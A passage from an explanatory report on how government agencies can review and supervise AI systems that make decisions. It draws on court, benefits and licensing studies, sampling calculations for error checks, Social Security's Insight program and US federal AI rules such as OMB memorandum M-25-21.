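Review has worked better where the AI system points to its evidence and the reviewer can check it quickly. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built such a tool with the Superior Court of Los Angeles (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). When a company sues someone over an unpaid debt and the person does not respond, the company can ask for a default judgment. Court attorneys must then check that the company's paperwork meets more than a dozen legal requirements, and they have about four minutes per case.

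Those checks were often close to a formality even without AI. The court granted all 92 requests in one sample, but Worledge and colleagues found that six had defects serious enough that it should have rejected them.

The new tool recommends whether each requirement is met and highlights the passages in the original file that it relied on. In a controlled study, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with the tool were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than students without it. They caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without the tool had judged correctly.

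Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the tool. On average across the seven requirements studied, students alone were right about 88% of the time, the tool alone about 93%, and students with the tool about 94%. Students with the tool did slightly better than the tool alone on six requirements and slightly worse on one, but these differences were too small to be statistically reliable. Still, the court receives up to 30,000 such requests a year, so a gain of one percentage point on a single requirement could mean up to 300 fewer errors a year.

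The tool helped most with facts that could be anywhere in a file of about 55 pages. Accuracy rose from 78% to 88% on the date of the last payment and on whether the company had sued in time. Finding a date takes much longer than confirming it once someone has highlighted it. A licensing official could confirm the expiry date on an insurance certificate in the same way, but not whether a Polish diploma is equivalent to a local one, because no single passage settles that.

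Officials can also improve on an AI system when they have information that it lacks. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a trial in a US child protection agency, where teams of about five social workers meet each morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams could use or ignore a risk score from 1 to 20 for a random part of a sample of 4,681. A statistical model calculated the scores from past child welfare records. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group, although the agency did not investigate more families overall.

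The teams decided which families to investigate using both the model's scores and the details of the new report, which the model lacked. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score helped them concentrate on what had changed in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams made better decisions than the model would have made alone, but they could not test this directly because letting the model decide by itself was neither legal nor practical. The group discussion may have helped too. An official who reviews a queue of licence refusals alone, using the same documents as the AI system, lacks both the extra information and colleagues to discuss the cases with.

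In other trials, AI help made little difference. Magesh, Martin and colleagues tested a tool that drafts follow-up questions for unemployment claimants in Colorado and their former employers (*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, 2026). Eight of the state's adjudicators worked on 200 past claims, using the tool in alternate weeks, and six quality reviewers compared the questionnaires without knowing which ones the tool had helped draft. The tool saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be due to chance, and did not noticeably improve quality. On complex claims, editing the drafts took up the time the tool had saved.

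Yet all eight adjudicators called the tool useful, so an agency should not judge a review process by whether its reviewers say they like it. The tool did seem to help two adjudicators who said it often suggested new topics. Their questionnaires were weaker than their colleagues' without the tool but not with it. Magesh and colleagues used a small model from 2024 that could run on the state's own computers, and a current model might do better.

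Judges seem to be at little risk of automation bias so far. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that the first field trial of risk scores in criminal justice (n = 1,891) found no effect, and that the available studies do not show judges relying too much on such tools. Judges are used to disagreeing with people and rarely lose their jobs for it, while a junior licensing official on a six-month contract is in a weaker position to disagree.

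### Nineteen minutes per case

The earlier estimate of 20 minutes per case assumed that the licensing agency's ten reviewers spent all their working time on reviews. After training and meetings, each has about 1,600 hours a year for reviews, or 16,000 in total, which allows about 19 minutes per case. On the same basis, the 50 officials who used to decide the applications had 96 minutes per case.

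Nineteen minutes is long compared with the four minutes in Los Angeles, but the work is repetitive. If the AI system gets 2% of cases wrong, a reviewer who reads 23 cases a day will see a wrong decision about once every two days. A reviewer who is right to agree 98% of the time can easily start agreeing out of habit. One who approves cases faster than anyone could read them, or who never overrides the system, is probably not checking much. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that agencies should monitor approval speed and override rates.

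*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several remedies for automation bias. An agency can have reviewers reach their own view before they see the AI system's answer, or make them give reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing. It can also limit their workload and audit some of the cases in which they agreed with the system. But most of these remedies take time. Reaching an independent view means deciding the case from scratch, which used to take 96 minutes, and doing that for every application would require all 50 officials again.

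The agency therefore has to choose where to spend its 16,000 hours. Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 applications are difficult and the system proposes to refuse 5,000, though not necessarily the same ones.

| What the ten reviewers do | Cases they read | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Read every decision with equal care | 50,000 | 19 minutes |
| Read routine cases quickly and difficult ones slowly | 50,000 | 10 minutes if routine, 102 if difficult |
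| Decide some cases independently, then compare | 10,000 | 96 minutes |
| Read only the proposed refusals | 5,000 | 192 minutes |

Dividing the cases into routine and difficult looks like the best option if the agency can tell in advance which are which. In the earlier example, the system made 400 errors on demolition licences, and nobody would have classed those applications as difficult until someone had counted the errors. If officials read only the refusals, each refused builder gets more than three hours of an official's attention, twice as much as before. The agency then has to rely on other safeguards, such as quality review of a sample, to catch unsafe builders who were wrongly approved.

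### The case for dropping the check

A reviewer can introduce errors as well as remove them. Suppose the ten reviewers catch 600 of the system's 1,000 wrong decisions but also wrongly reverse 1% of its 49,000 correct ones. That adds 490 new mistakes, so the total falls only from 1,000 to 890, and the reviewers work about 145 hours for each mistake avoided. If they wrongly reverse 1.5% of the correct decisions, the total rises to 1,135, and the agency would make fewer mistakes without reviewers. As an AI system improves, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions that they could wrongly reverse.

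The US Department of Transportation is considering whether workers always need to be in the loop, according to FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*. One of its agencies, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, oversees truck and bus companies. It handles about 500,000 inspections a year in an industry with around 7 million drivers, and it believes many fraudulent companies escape attention. Ankur Saini, the chief product and technology officer for several of the department's units, told a conference in 2026 that he saw no option but to take the human out of its most ambitious uses of AI, because otherwise the human "will always be your limiting factor."

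The scale of the work supports this argument. If the agency used AI in every inspection and an official spent ten minutes checking each result, the checks would occupy about 52 full-time staff. Saini wants to start with low-risk tasks, such as having an AI agent ask a company for documents. If the agent asks an honest company by mistake, the company can send the documents and loses only some time, so skipping the check seems reasonable. But waiting for an official slows the agency just as much when it revokes a company's licence, so speed alone cannot determine which decisions to hand over to AI. Saini acknowledged that the government has to be able to explain why it made a decision.

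Other federal officials at the conference took a firmer position. Melody Bell of the Department of Energy said her office would never remove humans from the process, and Tiffany Swygert, of the agency that runs Medicare, said its work was too complex for AI to replace people. Complex work is a good reason to keep experts, but it does not follow that an expert should check every routine output.

In *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) report similar worries among British public servants. They interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and people from charities and similar bodies between June and August 2025. Participants thought colleagues trusted AI outputs too readily, but they still wanted a human in the loop. One described a social worker who had used Microsoft Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that the summary raised something completely different. Reading the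 summary would have taken her little time, and without that check her client might not have received the right care plan.

Some people who worked on special educational needs also described a "liability mismatch" between those formally responsible for overseeing AI and those with the authority or ability to act. A reviewer in that position can become a moral crumple zone, blamed for mistakes they had little power to prevent. Formal review also covers only the AI use that an agency knows about. Lyu and colleagues heard that council staff were secretly putting internal case notes into ChatGPT, so an official might review a colleague's report without knowing that AI had summarised the evidence.

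### Hearing the individual's case

Counting errors assumes that every application has a right answer and that the documents contain it, which is not always true. For example, a builder's training college may have closed and lost its records, and the rule on qualifications may not cover that case. An official who learns this can ask for other proof, such as a letter from a former employer. A system that applies the rule exactly as written would refuse the builder, and a quality reviewer might count the refusal as correct.

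Parents of children with special needs have the same concern about AI-drafted support plans. One participant told Lyu and colleagues that their biggest fear is that "the nuance of their child will be lost" and all the plans will start to look the same. The law requires these plans to fit the individual child, so an accurate plan could still fail to meet that requirement. The same participant also said that an agency can monitor an AI tool for bias but cannot see the bias in somebody's head.

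This is a strong reason to keep a person available, but it does not require anyone to check all 50,000 decisions. A builder who has received a licence does not need to be heard. The agency could let the system issue straightforward approvals and have an official hear anyone the system would refuse. Some laws already entitle people to request this, but it would be risky to wait for builders to ask. Only 6% of defendants respond in Los Angeles debt cases, and Michigan's system treated people who did not answer its questionnaire as fraudsters.

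The agency should therefore contact every builder before a refusal takes effect. Speaking to each of the 5,000 builders for an hour would take less than a third of the reviewers' time and leave more than two hours to study each file. The official who speaks to the builder must be able to change the decision, since otherwise the builder's explanation cannot affect it.

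## How should an agency supervise an AI system day to day?

An official who speaks to a builder before refusing a licence may correct that refusal, but won't learn how often the AI system is wrong or which applicants it most often gets wrong. To find that out, somebody has to look at many decisions together. For the invented licensing agency, the work could go in this order:

1. The agency head names a system owner who can stop the system without asking anyone.
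2. Staff test the system on old applications before it decides new ones.
3. The owner releases it in stages, with officials checking every decision at first.
4. The agency logs each decision and the version of the system that made it.
5. Experienced officials re-examine a sample of decided cases.
6. Officials decide some cases without the system, for comparison.
7. The owner suspends all or part of the system if errors pass a threshold that the agency fixed in advance.
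8. Staff test the system again after every change.
9. The owner reports serious errors to the agency head and the vendor, and the agency tells the applicants.

### Testing before use

Wisconsin's unemployment agency tested its system at the start and then largely stopped. During the pandemic, the agency had a backlog of 770,000 claims and worked with Google to train a model on past claims. The model scored each claim on how likely it was that the agency should approve it. It could release a claim on hold or leave it for staff, but it could not refuse one. The agency cleared the backlog within a month, and a senior official said the AI "made no mistakes".

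State auditors were less impressed, according to *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025). The agency had no proper procedure for checking the model's accuracy after launch, and the projected weekly error rate ranged from 5.5% to 26.8%. Staff may have done no better. The federal measure of errors in such decisions was 29% to 33%, but it also counts faults such as a poor explanation, so the figures are not comparable. The agency rejected the auditors' call for continued testing, apparently because it understood this as a demand to retrain the model, which it thought necessary only after a major change in law or policy. But testing a model does not change it, and without tests the agency could not tell whether the model needed retraining.

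The choice of test cases can make a system look better than it is. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, and compared its labels with those of human coders. Yorke tried eight reasonable set-ups, which differed in details such as whether the instructions included examples. The default set-up's labels matched the human ones on 69.6% of the questions. The same labels matched on 79.0% when Yorke counted only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed. A licensing agency should therefore ask which applications a vendor left out of its tests. It should also have experienced officials agree on the right answers before they see the system's.

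### Release in stages

Tests on old applications cannot cover everything new applicants will submit, so the agency should begin with close review and relax it as evidence accumulates. Utah approved a pilot that works this way, which began on October 5, 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The pilot lets Nolla Health's AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions after they take effect. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

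The pilot concerns a licensed company, not an agency's own decisions, but an agency could release its own system in the same way. It would need to avoid concluding too much from the early stages. If a physician finds no errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients without an error, it could be as high as about 0.6%. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 would more likely than not fail to appear among the first 500.

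A licensing agency should also count each class of licence separately. Only about ten of its first 500 applications would be for demolition licences, so good overall results would be little evidence that the system handles demolition well. The owner could keep full review of demolition decisions until officials had checked 100 of them, which at that rate would take about 5,000 applications.

### What to log

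If the agency discovers in June that its system has been misreading an insurance rule, it needs to know which version made each decision and what documents that version had. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, sets out what a log should contain, including the data available at the time, the model version, any thresholds that applied, the outcome and whether a person overrode it. Solozobov is an independent researcher whose framework comes from financial fraud detection, and the paper analyses the framework without testing it in a working organisation.

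One of Solozobov's examples shows why thresholds belong in the log. A payment gets a fraud score of 0.72 and goes through because the system sends only payments that score 0.75 or more for review. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, investigators need to know whether the model scored it wrongly or somebody set the threshold too high, and they could not tell from a log that recorded only "passed".

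The log also has to contain the system's actual output, because running the same application again may give a different answer. Yorke ran the same default set-up five times, using the setting that is meant to make a model's answers least random, and 65 of the 1,200 questions still received a different label at least once. An agency should also keep its own copy of anything a vendor stores for it, because records are easily lost. Yorke's study began with 17 set-ups, but the raw outputs were lost when the cloud environment that held them was deleted, and usable labels and scores survived for only eight.

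A log entry can be short if the agency describes each version of the AI system in full elsewhere. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes a dossier for every system, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Each entry then needs only a version number that points to the right page of the dossier.

Logging is harder when several AI agents delegate tasks to one another. Solozobov scored four kinds of system on how well they supply six types of evidence. Fixed rules supplied five almost automatically, while multi-agent systems supplied none in full. These are one analyst's scores, but an agency that can't reconstruct how such a system reached a refusal has good reason not to let it make that decision.

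### How many cases to check

In a quality review, experienced officials re-examine a sample of decided cases. Suppose the system gets a share *p* of its decisions wrong, and the officials check *n* decisions chosen at random. Each decision has a chance of 1 − *p* of being right, so the chance that all of them are right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one error is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

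If 1% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one wrong decision. So if officials check 300 cases and find nothing wrong, they can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero.

Measuring an error rate takes many more cases than detecting that errors exist. For 95% confidence, the number needed is roughly:

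*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *d* is the margin of error. To estimate a 4% error rate to within one percentage point, the agency needs 1.96² × 0.04 × 0.96 / 0.01², or about 1,475 cases. Halving the margin to half a point would take four times as many cases.

Checking a case properly means deciding it again from the original documents, which takes the licensing agency's officials 96 minutes. The table shows what different samples would achieve and cost.

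| Cases checked | Chance of seeing an error if 1% are wrong | Chance if 0.1% are wrong | Margin when measuring a 4% error rate | Officials' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 3.8 points | 160 hours |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 2.2 points | 480 hours |
| 500 | 99% | 39% | 1.7 points | 800 hours |
| 1,475 | Almost 100% | 77% | 1 point | 2,360 hours |

The largest sample would use about 15% of the ten reviewers' 16,000 hours. The sample size hardly depends on how many decisions the agency makes, so an agency with 500,000 applications would also need about 1,475 cases. Large agencies can therefore measure their errors with much less reviewer time per decision than small ones.

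### Errors concentrated in one class

A random sample can give an accurate overall error rate and still miss a serious problem. Suppose the licensing system makes no mistakes except on demolition licences, where it gets 40% of 1,000 applications wrong. Those 400 errors are 0.8% of its 50,000 decisions. A random sample of 300 decisions would contain about six demolition cases, two or three of them wrong. There is a 9% chance that the sample would contain no errors.

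Even a manager who noticed the errors might not see the pattern. In the earlier example, the system also got 2% of its other decisions wrong, which would add about six errors to the sample. The manager would then have about eight errors, only two or three of them on demolition licences. If two of six demolition cases are wrong, the true error rate for demolition could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

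Officials can fix this by sampling each class separately, which statisticians call stratified sampling. With the same 300 checks, they could take 100 demolition cases and 200 from all other classes. They would expect to find about 40 errors among the demolition cases, too many to overlook, and could estimate the error rate there at between 30% and 50%.

The agency then has to weight the results when it calculates an overall error rate, because demolition accounts for a third of the sample but only 2% of applications. With four errors among the 200 other cases, the unweighted rate is 44 in 300, or nearly 15%. Multiplying each class's error rate by its share of all applications and adding the results gives the correct rate, about 2.8%.

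Sampling by class works only if staff choose the right classes. The fault might affect builders who insure through one trade association, whatever licence they want, and nobody may have thought to divide the cases by insurer. Adding classes quickly increases the work, since 30 classes with 50 checks each require 1,500 checks. In *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, the US Administrative Conference recommends combining methods such as peer review, random sampling and targeted review. The licensing agency could take most of its sample by class, keep some of it fully random in case of faults nobody has imagined, and use the rest to follow up complaints, though these will seldom reveal a wrong approval.

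### Comparison with human decisions

An agency whose system gets 2.8% of cases wrong also needs to know whether officials would do better. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose leaving a random set of cases to human officials and comparing the results. They call this prospective benchmarking, and it is the held-out comparison in the sequence above. *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Administrative Conference, recommended that policymakers consider requiring it.

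Random selection matters because it makes the system the only systematic difference between the held-out cases and the rest. If an agency instead compares this year's AI decisions with last year's human ones, the applicants may have changed. If it compares offices that volunteered to use a tool with offices that refused, the volunteers may have better managers. Engstrom and Ho criticise the US Social Security Administration for making this second kind of comparison in a trial that grouped similar cases together.

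The method is especially useful for choosing whom to inspect. If inspectors visit only the firms that a model ranks as riskiest, the agency never learns what it missed among the rest. Engstrom and Ho knew of no serious attempt to compare the output of the SEC's model for reading investment advisers' disclosures with an investigator's own assessment, particularly for disclosures the model did not flag. An agency such as the EPA could have inspectors choose some sites without seeing the model's ranking and visit a few others chosen at random.

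Held-out comparisons can also reveal automation bias, if officials who see the system's advice decide very differently from those who don't. They give an agency a standard to hold a vendor to, even when the agency cannot examine the vendor's model. And because some officials keep deciding whole cases, the agency still has people who know how to do it.

The main drawback is that the held-out cases don't benefit from the system. Holding out 500 licence applications would take about 800 hours, and those builders might wait longer. Five hundred cases would also be too few to compare error rates reliably. If officials got 2% wrong and the system 2.8%, officials would make about ten errors and the system about 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Detecting that gap reliably would take more than 5,000 cases on each side.

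The agency can learn more from 500 cases by also running the system on them, without showing officials the result. At those error rates, the system and the officials would disagree on about 23 cases if their mistakes are unrelated. A panel of senior officials could review each disagreement and decide which answer was right. The disagreements would also show which kinds of case the system handles poorly, which may be more useful than a precise error rate.

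One weakness Engstrom and Ho discuss is that officials who have worked with an AI system for years may have learned to look only for the faults it flags, and so would miss what it misses. Engstrom and Ho suggest including people who had long experience before the system arrived. Another weakness is that officials who fear for their jobs may take unusual care over the held-out cases, while those who like the system may copy what it would do. Having officials work in teams should make both harder. Engstrom and Ho leave open how many cases to hold out and how often to repeat the exercise.

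### Are human decisions a good standard?

A more basic objection is that officials may themselves be wrong or inconsistent. Social Security's administrative law judges hear appeals from people whose disability claims the agency has refused. Individual judges' allowance rates for typical claims ranged from 37% to 82%, according to FEDweek's account of a GAO study. In *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025), the agency's inspector general was still looking for the causes of such differences. An AI system that matched one judge almost perfectly could therefore disagree with another in nearly half of cases.

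Reviewers who check decisions also disagree with each other. In an earlier audit, the SSA Office of the Inspector General examined 275 decisions by judges and questioned 216 of them. The agency's own quality division then reviewed those 216 and would have let 88, about two-fifths, stand.

This objection is a strong reason not to treat any single official's answer as correct, but a weaker reason not to compare the AI system with officials. An agency deciding whether to keep the system needs to know how it compares with the staff who would replace it, including the mistakes they make. For this reason, Ho and colleagues recommend measuring human performance before introducing AI. Where officials disagree, the agency can have two of them decide each held-out case independently. If they disagree on 10% of cases, a system that disagrees with each of them on 10% agrees with them as often as they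 agree with each other. If most of the disagreements concern one rule, the agency should probably clarify that rule before blaming anyone.

The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has measured its staff in this way for decades. GAO found in 1987 that the agency's telephone helpline gave wrong or incomplete answers 38% of the time. The IRS objected to the auditors' methods and in 1988 built its own system of test calls, which GAO then found reliable. The IRS now reviews a random sample of recorded calls and reports that about nine in ten answers are right. An agency with figures like these can compare a new AI system with its staff, but most unemployment offices would have no such figures to use.

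The IRS also learned that it has to check whether staff use a tool. In 1989 it tried a computer program that guided helpline staff through the questions to ask. Early results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy, but GAO pointed out that the IRS had not considered whether staff used the program properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused to pay for more until the IRS had tested the program further.

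### Social Security's quality review and Insight

Social Security has one of the most developed internal systems for checking an agency's decisions. Since the 2011 fiscal year, staff have reviewed randomly chosen decisions in claimants' favour before any money goes out. They can send a case back to the judge or change the result. A successful claimant typically receives about $270,000 over a lifetime, but these reviews covered only 1.6% of favourable decisions in 2014 and 2015.

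The appeals office also recorded why it and the courts sent cases back, and charted which errors were common in which places. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports that nearly all the errors were inadvertent. Staff had developed shortcuts that usually led to the right result but sometimes broke the rules. In response, the office provided training and rewrote guidance that people kept misreading. These remedies depended on counting errors across thousands of cases, because a shortcut that usually works looks harmless in any single file.

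The office also drew on the same records to build Insight, a program that checks the text of a judge's decision for about 30 kinds of possible error. For example, it can compare an age-related rule that the judge cited with the claimant's date of birth. Insight does not decide claims or propose a remedy. It checks human decisions, but an agency could use a similar program to check decisions that AI wrote.

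The appeals office tested Insight with 46 volunteers in early 2017 and offered it to all its staff that August. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019) describes the office's study of about 50,000 cases from the following five months. Analysts who used Insight recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who did not, and spent 4.7 fewer days on each case. Their superiors returned 12.6% of their cases for more work, compared with 21.5% of the other analysts' cases.

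These results are encouraging, but using Insight was voluntary. Careful analysts may have been keener to use it, or people may have used it more on cases that suited it. Engstrom and Ho suggested a simple test, switching Insight off for a random set of cases. The agency did not do this in the studies the inspector general examined. The office also stopped tracking Insight's performance after five months, because somebody had to update the reports by hand.

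Social Security's hearing offices, where judges and their staff write decisions, introduced Insight to reduce the number of cases that came back on appeal. The inspector general could not tell whether it had done so, because the agency had counted how often staff used the program and what it flagged but had not compared the quality of decisions with and without it. The agency's policy office also had not checked whether the flags reflected its rules correctly. In a survey, about a quarter of users did not find the flags useful. Social Security agreed to develop better measures.

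*Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (The Regulatory Review, 2022) points out that software that checks decisions could let agencies examine every one instead of a small sample. For the licensing agency, this would largely solve the problem of finding errors in a rare class, if the software recognised them. But a second AI system may share the first one's mistakes. In Yorke's experiment, all eight set-ups agreed with each other but not with the human coders on the labels for 191 questions. Some of those human labels may be wrong, but agreement among copies of one model is poor evidence that the model is right. An agency should still have officials check a sample of the decisions its software has passed.

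### Which decisions reach a reviewer, and how often reviewers override them

Some agencies will not want officials to read every decision. A popular alternative, described in British government guidance, is to send them only the outputs the AI system seems uncertain about. The number of cases officials review can then depend on technical details that nobody regards as policy.

Yorke tested a rule of this kind in the study published in November 2026. The rule flagged any answer with a score below 0.99, where the score came from the probability the model gave its most likely label at one point in its output. The rule was useful under the default set-up. It flagged 36.0% of answers, and 83.6% of the unflagged answers were right, compared with 69.6% of all answers. When the model was instructed to reason step by step first, the same rule flagged only 0.9%, and the unflagged answers were hardly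 more accurate than the rest. Across the eight set-ups, the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%, although the set-ups differed in accuracy by only about two points.

At those rates, the licensing agency's reviewers would receive either 450 or 20,500 of the 50,000 decisions. Yorke warns that when a model reasons before answering, the program may take the score from a point before the final answer, so the score may not measure confidence in that answer. The result does not show that reasoning makes models overconfident. But an agency whose program has the same flaw might notice only that few decisions reach its reviewers. It should therefore check a sample of the decisions that the rule did not flag, and repeat the check whenever someone rewrites the instructions.

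The agency should also track how often reviewers override the system and compare that with the error rate from its quality review. A low override rate is hard to interpret alone, because it would be fine if the system were almost always right. But if the system is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers reverse 0.2% of its decisions, they are catching at most a tenth of its errors.

If cases are assigned at random, a manager can learn from comparing how often reviewers override the system. Each of the ten reviewers would see about 100 wrong decisions a year. A reviewer who overrides four decisions while colleagues override 80 or 90 is probably approving cases without reading them, though the manager should look at some of the files before concluding that. A reviewer with 600 overrides may have misunderstood a rule or may have noticed something the others missed. Setting a target for overrides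 would be a bad idea because reviewers could meet it by reversing correct decisions.

Override rates are also useful as an early warning, because the agency may not learn for years that it licensed an unsafe builder. Solozobov recommends watching for changes in override rates, in the time people take to decide and in the kinds of data coming in. If overrides on roofing licences double in the week after an update, the owner should investigate without waiting for complaints. But Solozobov admits that such records cannot show whether a reviewer actually thought about a case, so somebody has to read a sample of cases, including ones where the reviewer agreed with the system as well as ones where the reviewer overrode it.

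### When to suspend the system

Before anything goes wrong, the agency should decide what would make it suspend the system. Otherwise, the system's owner will have to make that decision while applications pile up and the people who bought the system argue for more time. A threshold for suspension can apply to a single class of application, so that a problem with demolition licences, for example, does not force the agency to suspend the whole system.

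For example, the owner could suspend decisions on any class in which at least three of the last ten sampled cases were wrong. If the true error rate is 2%, ten cases will include three or more errors less than once in 1,000 times, so false alarms will be rare. The rule will trigger a suspension in 83% of samples if the error rate is 40%, but in only 7% if it is 10%. To detect smaller problems, the agency would need a second threshold based on more cases, collected over several months. Some errors, such as a refusal that cites a document the applicant never sent, should lead to suspension after a single case.

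The ten reviewers could not take over all 50,000 applications, so the agency should also decide in advance which applications can wait and which other staff could help.

### Testing again after a change

Further training, new instructions or a vendor's update can make an AI system get cases wrong that it used to get right. The agency should keep a fixed set of old applications with agreed answers, including examples of every kind of error it has found, and test the system on them after each change. It should also run this test after changing an application form or a review threshold.

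Before comparing two versions, staff should run the old version twice to see how much its results vary. In Yorke's experiment, pairs of runs with the same set-up disagreed on 2.78% of labels on average, which would be about 28 cases in a set of 1,000. If a new version differs from the old one on 30 of those 1,000 cases, the change may have had almost no effect. If it differs on 100, officials should read those cases before the new version decides anything. Yorke's alternative set-ups differed from the default on between 5.0% and 11.6% of labels.

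The agency also has to know when the model has changed. Yorke accessed GPT-4o under its general name instead of a dated version, and made the repeat runs about five months after the main experiment. Yorke therefore could not fully separate the effect of a different set-up from the effect of changes to the model. An agency can avoid this by requiring the vendor to supply a dated version and to give notice before withdrawing it.

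A fixed set of test cases becomes less useful as staff adjust the system to do well on it, and as the rules change. The agency should add recent cases regularly. After a major update, the agency should return to close review for a while, as if the system were new.

### Reporting errors

Somebody who notices an error needs to know where to report it. Insight had a built-in way to send comments to its developers, but 97 of 274 users in the inspector general's survey said there was no way to submit feedback. The agency described the amount of feedback as "fairly minimal". A reviewer at the licensing agency should be able to report a suspected fault from the screen where they correct the decision, and should hear what came of the report.

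After a serious error, the owner should report which versions had the fault, when it began, how many applicants it may have affected and what the agency has done for them. The vendor needs a copy of the report because other customers may have the same problem. Staff may be reluctant to write these reports if they expect an opponent to use them in court, so the agency needs clear rules about what they must record.

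The people who measure errors should not work for the system owner. Engstrom and Ho observe that agencies have little incentive to find out when an AI system has gone wrong, because they would rather publicise successes. An owner who pushed for the system has little incentive to find out either. A small quality team that reports directly to the agency head would be better placed to report errors, and the owner would find it harder to claim later that they had not been told.

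### Paying for supervision

Checking 1,500 decided cases and holding out another 500 would take about 3,200 hours a year, a fifth of the ten reviewers' time, leaving them about 15 minutes for each remaining decision instead of 19. This is probably worthwhile, because reviewers will seldom find anything in four extra minutes on a routine file, whereas checking 50 demolition cases from the original documents would almost certainly expose an error rate of 40%.

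Managers may cut quality reviews when applications build up, because applicants notice delays sooner than errors. GAO found that Social Security curtailed two of its five quality reviews in 2016 because it had moved staff to help decide claims faster. An agency with an AI system will face the same temptation, and it is also most likely to give the system more work during a backlog. The agency head could protect the reviews by giving the quality team its own budget and requiring the system's owner to stop expanding it whenever the sampling falls behind.

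## What do current laws and government rules require?

Some governments require parts of this supervision, so an agency there would break the rules if it dropped its tests to clear a backlog. The rules differ in which decisions they cover and what applicants can demand. Some apply only to automated decisions, and others only to systems that learn from data.

### The US memorandum on agency use of AI

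The main US rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which OMB issued as memorandum M-25-21. It binds executive departments and independent regulators such as the SEC, but does not cover national security systems or programs that only follow rules written by people. Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS only followed such rules, so the memorandum would probably not have applied to either even if a US federal agency had run them. It would apply to a model trained on past cases, like the Dutch one.

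Every agency must appoint a chief AI officer, and nearly all must publish a list of their AI uses each year. Stricter duties apply only to high-impact AI, whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. The agency must test such a system before deploying it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and arrange suitable human oversight. It must also let users and the public give feedback where appropriate. People affected by the decisions must have access to "timely human review" and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".

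A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system must examine the impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. OMB encourages agencies to choose a signatory who is accountable for what the AI system achieves. That official is similar to a system owner, although the memorandum does not explicitly give the signatory power to stop the system.

These duties do not apply to small, short pilots that the chief AI officer has certified. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Otherwise, an agency had to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply by April 3, 2026.

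How an agency reads "principal basis" determines whether the duties cover AI-assisted decisions. OMB wrote that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, took a narrower view in August 2026. OPM advised that an AI output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. It therefore concluded that tools for evaluating job applicants are usually not high-impact, although OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used as a principal basis for employment decisions.

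Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that the guidance was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions. But he objected that a tool could greatly affect who gets hired, by summarising and recommending job candidates, without being subject to the safeguards.

OPM's argument is reasonable where the official's review is independent. But an agency can only find out whether it is by measuring how reviewers behave, and testing and monitoring are among the duties the agency can skip under OPM's reading. If the hypothetical licensing agency adopted this reading, it could class its system as low-impact because ten officials review the decisions, without checking whether they ever catch an error.

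The later changes to OMB's rules are mostly about purchasing. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) required agencies to update their policies by March 11, 2026, so that contracts for language models include terms on the administration's principles against ideological bias. Agency staff must also have a way to report outputs that violate these principles. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it. As of July 2026, OMB's list of memoranda contained no replacement for M-25-21.

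Separate rules determine which AI materials an agency must keep. Under the US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. A draft or summary may become one if, for example, the agency relies on it to make a decision. Even then, it may be an "intermediary" record, which staff may be able to destroy once they have created the next document. An agency could therefore comply with records law and still be unable to show what its AI system had recommended. A licensing agency that wants to trace old errors needs its own, stricter rule on keeping outputs.

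### Canada's four impact levels

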